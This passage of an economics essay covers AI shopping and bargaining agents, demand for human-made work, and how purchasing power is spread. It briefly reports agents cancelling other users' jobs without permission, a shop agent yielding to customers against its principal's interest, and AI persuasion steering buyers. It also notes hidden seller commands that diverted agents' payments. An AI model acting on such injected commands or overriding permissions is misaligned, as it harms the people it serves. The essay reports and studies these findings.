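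When the market showed each agent the three best matches for its customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. With a hundred results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see, which casts doubt on the hope that AI agents will increase competition by comparing everything on offer.

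The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and in many cases they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. How much customers lost would depend on how much better the later offers were.

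Some businesses tried to cheat with fake awards, invented reviews, scares about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hidden commands to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and hidden commands often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. Stronger models were much harder to manipulate in these ways, but they were no less biased towards first offers.

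#### What newer models get right

Always taking the first option has become a fault of weak models. Kireyev found it in only five of the 28 models, all of them small by current standards, with no more than eight billion parameters. But the test was lenient, because a model passed if it chose the first-listed hotel less than 85% of the time, and one model that passed chose it about 81% of the time.

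*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures each marketing cue's pull by the price premium it can offset, still found a strong bias towards the first option. A later poster by the mock-shop team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, found that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro favour different positions on the page, so no single position is best for a seller. In a revised version of the mock-shop study, the team found that newer agents did better when one product was clearly best, but that a model update could sharply change which products sold.

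Platforms could exploit whatever bias remains. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which platforms and sellers both profit from this bias without making an agreement. The result depends heavily on the bonus the simulation gives the top position, which is nearly nine times as large as the whole range of differences in price and quality. A platform would gain much less from agents that mostly followed price.

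### A shopkeeper that wanted to please

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, tested one of Anthropic's Claude models as a seller. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. It found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees.

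The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and gave discount codes to people who asked for them. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

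Claudius was supposed to make a profit for its principal, but it mostly did what its customers wanted. It gained nothing from this, whereas a human shop assistant who gives friends a discount at least gets some goodwill in return. Anthropic suspects that Claudius gave in so easily because it was trained to be helpful.

In the second phase, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools and set procedures, and few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. An AI chief executive called Seymour Cash helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Seymour approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

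Anthropic changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much each one contributed to the results. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for bargains. Those who kept trying could still fool the agents. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids. Staff also persuaded Claudius that an employee named Mihir had won an election to become the shop's actual chief executive.

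### Agents that bargain with each other

In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents represent both buyers and sellers in trades of employees' real belongings. For *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then received $100 and bargained for a week without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

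The agents followed many of their principals' wishes, including one man's request that his agent bargain like an exasperated cowboy. They also made mistakes that a person would not make, such as buying one principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and honoured the deals from only one, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. When the same item sold once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more for it, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

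Instructions about how to bargain seemed to matter much less than which model people had. People who asked for aggressive tactics sold their goods for about $6 more, but they had also set higher asking prices. After accounting for that, Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions, whether people were buying or selling.

People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They and the people with the stronger model rated the fairness of their deals almost identically on a seven-point scale. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred their results with Opus while 11 preferred those with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, but the survey was too small to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction. The prices are better evidence of the disadvantage, because Anthropic assigned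 the models at random.

If better agents cost more, richer people could get better prices as well as having more to spend. Some of that price advantage comes at other people's expense, since the buyer paid the extra $27 for the bike. The advantage would disappear if everyone had equally good agents.

Economists have long known that people can get a better deal by bargaining through a representative who is less desperate to reach one. Hadfield and Koh note that people could give an AI agent almost any attitude to bargaining, so each side might keep making its agent tougher until both lose the trade. There is little sign of this in Anthropic's results so far, but its participants were trading with colleagues, and some had asked their agents to be nice.

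The order of events affects bargaining as well as shopping. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first agent to make an offer might ask for almost any profit, and the opening offers from the other side then clustered around that figure. The second side could have opened with any offer, so the wishes of the people it represented do not explain the clustering. The models also differed in whether they held out for a better price or settled to be sure of a trade.

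### When everyone has their own agent

An agent that serves its own user well may still get in the way of other people's agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator, which is one agent working for a whole group, with a team of agents that each worked for one person. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios. In one setting, four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the others, programmers wanted their changes in a software release before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups ordered food or booked trips together.

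The results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with team members able to message each other, were:

| | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

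In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the team did. The user's agent usually passed the request on, but the agent that placed the order often had not read the message by then.

With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total, but the people whose jobs were cancelled or cut back lost out.

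Each setting needed its own fairly simple fix. Clearer rules for the clinic's agents raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's. In the group bookings, blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 45.5% when the same runs were repeated without this change. With the computing budget, a team leader told to put the most valuable jobs first did better than the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

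Nobody in these experiments could pay for a larger share of the computing budget, and no price rose when it ran short, so the results do not show that a central planner beats a market. The coordinator's success was also measured by how much the researchers had decided each job was worth. Outside the laboratory, someone would have to decide whose job counted for more.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found a different problem, that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice. Groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between two options. Giving each agent a different number raised the average number of successes for OpenAI's Sol model from 6.00 to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. For Sol, the numbers helped only when they set the agents apart. Another model, Haiku, made the same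 choice every time, regardless of the numbers.

The experiment supports the suspicion that copies of one model will make the same mistakes, though it did not involve shopping. Shared mistakes would move prices instead of cancelling out.

### Whether the wants are the buyer's own

So far, the question has been how well an agent carries out its principal's wishes, but those wishes may themselves come from producers. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers in rich countries use advertising and salesmanship to create the wants that they then satisfy. If so, purchases of a product are a poor reason to think the economy needed to make it. Consumer sovereignty also becomes partly circular, since buyers direct firms through wants that those firms helped create.

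Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from basic ones such as food and shelter. Few people would want novels if nobody had written any, but that does not make readers' love of novels worthless or any less their own. He added that producers influence wants but do not determine them, because many producers compete for the same buyers and each buyer can choose among those producers.

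An experiment can test how far a single seller can move a buyer, though it can't settle whether a learned want deserves as much respect as an inborn one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to one of five AI models.

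| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI assistant that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

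If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Listing those books first therefore made little difference, but persuasion made a large one. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect of persuasion. None of the five models was significantly more persuasive than the others, so the effect came from the instruction to sell rather than from any particular model.

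Afterwards, people could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between those the AI had persuaded and those who had used the search engine. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points among people the AI had tried to persuade, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept theirs changed their minds.

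Galbraith's supporters could cite the 61%, and Hayek's could cite the people who still wanted their book once they knew. But the participants already liked e-books, so the AI redirected an existing want rather than creating one. Most also preferred a dollar to the book they had picked, which suggests the choice mattered little to them. People might be harder to steer when choosing a car or a pension.

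The experiment is most troubling for Hayek's point about competition, because each person dealt with a single assistant and no rival seller could reply. Someone who shops only through one assistant is in much the same position, since competing sellers can reach them only through that assistant. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) adds that recommendations that seem good can make people less inclined to look at alternatives.

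An assistant may also favour its maker's products when no advertiser is paying. The newsletter Latent Space asked leading models to recommend products in 161 categories. Anthropic's models tended to recommend Anthropic's tool for programmers, and OpenAI's tended to recommend OpenAI's. There were exceptions, and a model may have more information about its maker's products. Either way, the maker influences a recommendation that is meant to serve the user.

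#### An honest shortlist that misleads

Even an unbiased assistant can affect what people choose. When the retailer Williams-Sonoma added a larger, more expensive bread maker to its range, sales of its existing one rose, although neither that product nor its price had changed. Guo and colleagues built this kind of comparison effect into a model of AI shopping.

In an invented example, a buyer values product A at $100 and buys it for $60, for a gain of $40. The only other product in the shop is much worse. An AI assistant then searches more widely and correctly lists the two best options: A, now at $58, and B, which costs $41 and which the buyer values at $80. A is still the better choice, with a gain of $42 against $39.

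But the difference in price now stands out, and the buyer starts to count each dollar's worth of quality as only 80 cents. The gain from A then seems to be $80 − $58 = $22 and the gain from B $64 − $41 = $23, so the buyer chooses B. The real gain from B is $39, a dollar less than the buyer gained before using the assistant, even though A has become cheaper and the assistant ranked both products correctly.

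An agent that chose for the buyer would have picked A. Handing over the whole decision can therefore prevent some mistakes that advice would cause, provided the agent knows what the buyer wants. This result is theoretical. Guo and colleagues find that buyers can gain overall even when some lose. Sellers also change their prices in response to AI, whether it advises buyers or chooses for them, and prices can rise.

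### From an office shop to an economy

Random assignment makes several of these findings fairly secure. For example, a meaningless badge changed what the agents bought in the mock shop. The size of such effects across an economy is much less certain, because sellers and developers would respond to them. Only one seller used AI in the test of rewritten descriptions, and the gains might cancel out if every seller did. The agents in Microsoft's simulated market did not learn from earlier purchases, but real customers might abandon an agent that always took the first offer.

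Few of the trials asked people to do the same shopping. Allouah and colleagues point out that human shoppers also trust badges and favour products near the top of a page. An agent with these biases might still save its user time and money, so evidence of bias does not show that delegating is a mistake.

The trials also cover a narrow part of economic life, mostly purchases for personal use such as hotel rooms, meals, books and used belongings. No agent decided how many factories to build or whether to reinvest a company's profits, and under full automation those decisions could matter more than shopping. The buyers did not have to earn their money. Anthropic gave each person in its market $100, and in the simulated markets the researchers assumed that customers could pay.

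## Evidence that buyers will pay for human work

Outside an experiment, shoppers need an income. A common reply to fears about lost wages is that people with money will always want humans to do some things, even if machines could do them just as well. If enough buyers prefer human work for enough goods and services, people would still earn wages under full automation, and purchasing power would stay fairly widely spread.

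In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic", which means that buyers specifically want a human to provide them. A billion robots could not add one concert to the supply of concerts by human singers. Many economists have therefore been too quick to reason that if machines can do everything and outnumber us, their owners must earn more than workers do, just as everyone who isn't Italian earns more in total than the Italians.

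### The relational sector

Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that buyers value partly because a human took part. Imas's *What will be scarce?* includes nurses, teachers, therapists, tailors and live performers. A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of the work. In Patel's interview, Imas gave the example of a doctor whose paperwork and phone calls are automated, but whose patients would still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person.

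The economist Daniel Susskind separates two reasons why people might keep a human in a job. "Preference limits" to automation arise where people like a human to do the task, perhaps because they admire the skill or want sympathy from someone who can feel it. For example, people still watch humans play chess, though computers have outplayed the best human players for decades. "Moral limits" arise where people think a human ought to do the task, such as sentencing a criminal, regardless of what they would enjoy or find convenient.

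Susskind does not think either limit is secure. Patients who prefer a human doctor might change their minds if an AI doctor became much better, and people might even come to prefer machine-made art. Moral limits are firmer where people object to having a machine judge at all than where they object only to its mistakes. Even a secure limit may not create many jobs, since one chess match can entertain millions of people and a country needs a limited number of judges.

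Imas opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to improve its thin margins, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store. The company also brought back ceramic cups and better seats, so it is hard to know how much the baristas mattered. Gijs, who writes a newsletter about AI, asks whether a humanoid robot that chatted with customers and wrote notes on their cups would have done just as well.

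### What people pay when the money is real

Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the idea by asking people to bid real money for art prints. They told some bidders that a human had made the print and others that an AI had. They also varied whether the print was the only copy or one of 500. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-made one. But in the interview with Patel, Imas said that the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI-made print. The 21% figure is therefore uncertain, though in both accounts being the only copy added more value to the human-made print.

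Both percentages compare a unique print with one of 500 copies, so neither is the premium for human work. If both kinds of print sold for $10 when there were 500 copies, a unique human print would sell for $14.40 and a unique AI print for $12.10. The human premium would then be 19% for unique prints and zero for the others. In the interview, Imas said that bidders valued the unique human print much more than the unique AI one, but he gave no figure.

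The role of uniqueness fits an earlier theory, from *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2022), that people want a thing more when others want it and cannot have it. In one of the paper's experiments, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a randomly chosen group would not be allowed to buy it. This motive helps artists only so much, because an artist who sells 500 copies to earn more makes each copy less desirable. Nurses have less of this problem, because an hour spent with one patient is never available to another.

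Other experiments have found no premium. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 296 people redesigned simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, as did 180 professionals from creative industries. An AI system also redesigned the games on its own, with only one attempt at each game and no way to test the result. Buyers then offered up to a dollar to play a redesigned game instead of the original for at least a minute.

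In the first group, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. They also offered less for the professionals' games than for the AI's. Across the whole experiment, the AI's games led by 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed them and by 6.0 cents when they did. Chance could easily explain that small change in the lead. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help the human-designed games either. Both amateurs and professionals had expected to beat the AI.

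These games cost very little, and their human designers had also used AI. Buyers who care about craft may not see much of it in a few messages to a coding agent, so the experiment provides little evidence about demand for handmade furniture. But it is a fair test of the hope that people will keep their jobs by using their superior taste to direct AI systems.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4. Half believed an acclaimed author, Jason Brown, had written it, while the other half knew it was by an AI. Those who knew thought the story less authentic and less worthy of publication. Yet both groups offered about 18 cents of a 50-cent bonus to read the ending. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no significant difference to what these people offered either.

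That is a reason to distrust surveys such as *Struggle Premium* (2026), in which 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans. But Abel and Johnson asked readers for offers halfway through the story, when they may have been curious about the ending regardless of who wrote it. Some of them might never have started a story labeled as AI-written.

*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) found in experiments from 2024 that listeners liked AI-generated songs better than human ones. Telling them that a song was AI-generated made them less keen to hear it again and less willing to pay for it. The effect came mainly from pop listeners. In a separate experiment with electronic dance music, the AI label did not lower ratings.

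Buyers may be paying for a particular person rather than for human work in general. Pop fans follow singers, and Imas thinks a unique print feels like a connection with its artist, whereas the game designers were strangers. Jason Brown doesn't fit this explanation well, since participants had read a short biography of him. If the explanation is right, the premium would go to stars and to people their customers know personally, such as a child's teacher, but not reliably to unknown designers.

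#### Knowing who made it

Any premium also depends on buyers knowing what they are buying. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers could not tell the two kinds of game apart. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses a test in which 11,123 people judged whether pictures were by humans or AI. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made, and even the people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose AI-made favourites. People tended to believe that their favourite was by a human. Buyers who prefer human art can therefore end up paying the owner of an image generator.

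Reliable labels would help, but they would not create demand. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues for verifying human work and cites Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated images. The paper treats Cara as early evidence that a separate market is forming, but not as evidence that human artists can charge more over the long term.

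### Whether people tire of machine-made goods

How much of their income people will spend on human work depends on the premium they will pay for each item, how quickly they tire of automated goods, and whether new automated goods keep appearing.

Suppose people spend $100 on human services and $100 on machine-made goods. The machines then produce 100 times as much, while the hours of human service and their price stay the same. If v is the value that people place on one more machine-made unit, as a fraction of its old value, the human share of spending is

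100 / (100 + 100 × 100 × v)

| What the extra output consists of | Spending on machine-made goods | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same, and each unit loses 99.9% of its value | $10 | 91% |
| More of the same, and each unit loses 90% of its value | $1,000 | 9% |
| 100 different goods, each as desirable as the first | $10,000 | 1% |

Workers with a small share are not necessarily poor. In the second row, an hour's pay buys ten times as many machine-made goods as before. But workers no longer do most of the spending, so they determine less of what the economy makes.

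Trammell thinks inventors will probably keep coming up with new things to buy, leaving only a negligible share of spending for work that can't be automated, though he says it could go either way. He imagines asking a Mongolian herder around 1400 about a future of plentiful machine-made goods. The herder might have predicted that people would soon have enough of them and spend almost everything on singers, whom nobody could automate. People did become much richer and machines much better, but inventors kept coming up with other things to buy, and the share of spending that goes to singers has stayed negligible.

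Imas replies that performers are the wrong example because the relational sector also includes education, care and hospitality, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much higher for restaurants, entertainment and education. He takes this as a sign that people will spend more on human services as automation makes them richer. He accepts that labour's share of income may shrink, but doesn't expect it to reach zero.

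In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answered that the rich have bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages. Yet society as a whole has become hundreds of times richer without spending a large share on performers. The spending of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American spends $40,000 today, because many of the things the American buys did not exist. Billionaires' budgets may likewise be a poor guide to what people will buy after another century of inventions.

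Trammell's argument about new goods seems stronger than Imas's evidence from rich households. Those households can rarely choose a fully automated school or nurse, so we can't tell from their spending how much they care that a human does the work. But the Mongolian example isn't conclusive either, because no product has yet been fully automated. Trammell notes that even for American computers and electronics, only about half the value along the whole supply chain goes to capital. New products have always needed human workers somewhere in the supply chain, so most people's jobs have never depended on buyers wanting human work for its own sake.

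### The figures nobody has

Imas told Patel that economists lack data on how consumer demand responds to prices and on which jobs are appearing or disappearing. The main American database of the tasks in each job is low-quality and outdated. For each product, researchers would need to ask people what they would pay if machines did everything, and what they would pay if a human still did one particular task. Nobody has done this across the economy. Patel added that no survey can measure demand for automated goods that do not exist yet, such as a drug that keeps improving people's health.

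The existing experiments also leave out most of the jobs in Imas's argument, which are in care, teaching and hospitality. Researchers have instead tested prints, stories, songs and games, which are easy to sell online. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered further auctions of artworks and of mugs with poems on them, but these would not fill that gap. The experiments also don't show whether buyers would still pay a premium if the human version cost 50 times as much as the automated one. A parent might pay 20% more for a human tutor but not 50 times as much, and under full automation the price gap could be that large.

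### Living off a few buyers

People who prefer human work, however strongly, can support human wages only if they have money to spend. Patel pointed out that only humans want a human barista. Machines can buy chips and steel from each other, but they have no reason to hire a ballerina. Human workers will also want machine-made goods, and money leaves the human part of the economy when they buy them. That money returns only when someone who earns income from machines spends it on human work.

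The invented economy of a hundred people shows how much this matters. After full automation, ten owners receive 2,000 from their machines and the other ninety receive nothing. Now suppose the owners spend a tenth of their income, 200, on human services. The ninety spend half their earnings on each other's services and half on machine-made goods, so their total earnings W are

W = 200 + 0.5 × W = 400

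or about 4.4 each, compared with 6 in wages before automation. They spend 200 on machine-made goods and thus direct a tenth of what the machines make. If the owners spent only 1% of their income on human services, the ninety would earn about 0.4 each and direct 1% of the machines' output.

These percentages match because the ninety, if they save nothing, spend exactly as much on machine-made goods as the owners pay them. Trading more with each other would raise their earnings but give them no more influence over the machines. Their influence would also shrink over time if the owners who reinvest the most came to hold most of the wealth, as Trammell expects.

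Competition among workers could push pay down further. Gijs imagines opening a bakery after losing a job to a robot, but many other people would have the same idea, and demand for artisanal bread is limited. Imas acknowledges that rich buyers also have limited time to enjoy concerts or massages. He thinks his argument works best for rich countries. Countries that now make goods for export would have fewer wealthy customers at home, and their workers could not provide in-person services, such as waiting tables, to customers on another continent.

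The number of buyers would affect workers' independence as well as their pay. A baker with 500 customers can offend one of them and stay in business, but a private tutor with a single employer risks losing their whole income, especially if thousands of others want the job. Such workers would also lose a form of leverage that many employees have today. When factory workers strike, production stops and the owner loses money. If musicians and nannies went on strike under full automation, the owner would go without live music and childcare, but the factories would keep running.

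This dependence would be weaker if ownership were widespread, because many small owners would buy services from each other. Governments could also buy human work. They already pay most schoolteachers, and could tax owners to employ many more teachers and nurses than the owners would hire for themselves. Those workers would have wages to spend without depending on any one rich household, but they would depend on the government continuing to tax owners and fund their jobs.

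## Who has purchasing power and who directs robots today

Most people today get their purchasing power from a job, and nearly every robot does a task that someone chose in advance. A person's influence over what the economy produces depends on their income, their assets and their job. The best figures come from the United States, which is also home to the companies that spend the most on AI.

### Wages

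American workers received 52.7% of what businesses outside farming produced in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. The share was about 11 percentage points higher in the first quarter of 2000, at 63.9%, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said the decline began in 2001, in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

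Over the latest year, output per hour rose 2.4%, while hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation. Owners gained much faster than workers, with profits per unit of output at corporations outside finance rising 18.7%.

International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives a lower figure for the same quarter, 49.6%. That figure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure covers only businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Both measures are at or near record lows, but mixing them would wrongly suggest a fall of three points.

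AI cannot explain most of the decline in the labour share, which began long before people used chatbots at work. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, an article from the mid-2010s, the economist Richard Freeman notes that the share fell in 26 of 30 rich countries between 1990 and 2009. Freeman thinks machines played a part, but also blames trade, immigration and weaker unions for rising inequality.

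The labour share is also a rough guide to ordinary people's purchasing power. It leaves out state pensions and other benefits, which many people live on, and it counts a chief executive's stock options as pay.

So far, the decline has not deprived American firms of customers. Consumer spending rose by 6.1% in the year to the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation, based on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCEC)* (2026). Total wages rose by only 4.2%, according to Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026). Baker, an economist, thinks that people saved less, and that richer households probably spent more because their shares had gone up.

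If Baker is right, owners' spending has partly made up for slow wage growth, as critics of the sales claim would expect. But workers still receive more than half of business output, so the figures are weak evidence about an economy where they receive none. Baker and Bivens both consider the boom fragile.

### Consumption and investment

Consumers were spending at a rate of $22.3 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, about two-thirds of GDP. Private investment, which includes new housing, made up 17.7% of GDP in 2025, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026). The rest is government purchases minus the trade deficit.

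Investment's share of GDP has hardly moved despite the AI boom, and it was higher in 2022, at 18.6%. Business investment excluding housing rose only from 13.8% of GDP in early 2025 to 14.1% in early 2026, according to FRED. By then, companies had mostly changed what they invested in, and Americans still consumed about as large a share of output as before.

Investment has contributed more than consumption to recent growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. Investment contributed 3.74 percentage points and consumption 2.78, although consumption is nearly four times as large, and trade subtracted 3.21 points, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate*. Baker attributes most of the wider trade deficit to imports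 of computer chips and related products, so part of what American companies spent on AI became income for people in other countries.

The boom also makes households compete with investors for the same resources. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while home building shrank at a rate of 3.3%, partly because data centres crowded it out. Baker describes businesses in several parts of the country that cannot find construction workers. A family that wants a new house needs the same electricians as a company building a data centre, and the company can usually pay more.

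Besides data centres, the causes include deportations, which have reduced the number of builders, and mortgage rates, which have risen by more than a percentage point in a year. Many economists blame AI spending for the rise in long-term interest rates, but Baker is not sure they are right.

A high consumption share would not prove that consumers are in charge, because the share can rise without consumers gaining power. In FRED's annual figures, US consumption rose from 74% of GDP in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932 because investment collapsed during the Depression, leaving consumption as a larger part of a much smaller economy.

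### How much the richest tenth spend

Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimated that the highest-earning 10% of households accounted for about 49% of American consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. Their share is a little under 25% in the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, which is based on households' reports of what they bought.

The two estimates differ mainly in method. Moody's starts with Federal Reserve data on income and wealth, estimates how much each group saved, and treats the rest as spending. Because it does not observe purchases, any error in its estimate of saving becomes an error in its estimate of spending. Suppose the richest tenth have $400 after tax and everyone else spends $300. If Moody's estimates that the richest save $100, it will attribute half of all spending to them, but if they actually save $200, their share is only 40%.

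The survey has the opposite weakness, because very rich people seldom answer long questionnaires about their shopping, and those who do may forget or leave out a lot.

The answer also depends on what counts as spending. The national accounts treat a hospital stay as the patient's consumption even when Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, pays the bill. A survey of what households pay themselves leaves out most of this spending. Including it lowers the rich's share of the total, and also adds a large amount of consumption that patients do not fully direct, because the government decides which treatments to cover.

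The true figure is probably between the two estimates. The top tenth includes many doctors, lawyers and engineers who live mainly on their pay, so even the higher estimate would not mean that owners of capital do half the spending. In the invented economy of a hundred people, the ten owners did 46% of the spending before automation, close to the Moody's estimate for the real top tenth. Unlike those owners, most people in the real top tenth would lose much of their income if machines took over their work.

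### Who decides to build data centres

Four companies planned about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, counting Alphabet and Meta at the top of their ranges. Fortune reported the plans in October. The same four spent about $410 billion in 2025.

| | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Who holds the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | shareholders, one vote per share |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | two founders, just over half |
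| Microsoft | about $170 billion | shareholders, one vote per share |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% |

Executives draw up these plans and answer for them to their boards of directors. Shareholders elect the directors but do not vote on the capital budget, and they usually learn its size when the finance chief announces it to investors. A few dozen people therefore decide how to spend a sum equal to about 3% of American consumer spending, though not all of it is spent in the United States and Amazon's part includes warehouses. But local authorities can still refuse planning permission, power companies can say they have no spare electricity, and lenders can ask for higher interest.

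#### How far the spending depends on sales to people

All four companies expect somebody to pay for what the data centres produce. Advertising brings in nearly all of Meta's revenue and most of Alphabet's. Advertisers mostly pay because they hope to sell things to people, so if consumers had no money, the advertising would be worth very little.

Microsoft's link to consumers is less direct. It rents computing power to businesses, and a supermarket that uses some to predict demand for milk still depends on people who drink milk. But in January 2026, Microsoft said that one AI developer, OpenAI, accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue. OpenAI can pay with money from subscribers, from firms that use its models, or from investors who expect it to earn much more later. Investors' money can keep data centres running for years before there are enough customers,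 though probably not forever.

Some of the spending is less closely tied to sales. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being too slow to build superintelligence was the greater risk. He may expect superintelligence to bring in customers eventually, but an executive who risks a loss that large is responding to rivals at least as much as to customers. This resembles the competitive pressure in cousin_it's scenario, although Meta's rivals threaten its position in the industry, not its physical safety.

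Nearly every part of the present boom depends on a forecast that people or firms serving people will pay, so the boom doesn't show that production can do without consumers. It does show that investors can move enormous resources on a forecast alone, years before anyone buys anything.

### Owning shares and having a say

Freeman argues that robots' effect on workers depends mainly on who owns the robots. He imagines a machine that can do a person's job and earn the same pay. If the worker owned the machine, they would keep the income and have their time free, but if somebody else owned it, the worker would be looking for another job at lower pay. Freeman does not expect unions or welfare states to close that gap, so he wants workers to own capital through pension funds, mutual funds and, above all, shares in their own employers.

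The wealthiest tenth of American households held about 87% of household-owned shares and mutual funds in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts. The wealthiest 1% held about half, and the poorer half of households held about 1%.

Those figures somewhat overstate the concentration because they leave out shares in workplace retirement plans, which matter more to the middle class. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which includes them, found that 58% of families owned shares in 2022. Most of those families own little. A household with $20,000 in shares that pay out 2% a year gets $400 a year, too little to replace wages.

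Even widespread ownership would not give people the power implied by Freeman's title. A share carries a right to income and a right to vote, but most savers end up with only the income.

An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, such as the 500 largest, and the fund's manager casts the votes attached to those shares. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. Some fund managers now let savers choose among a few general voting policies.

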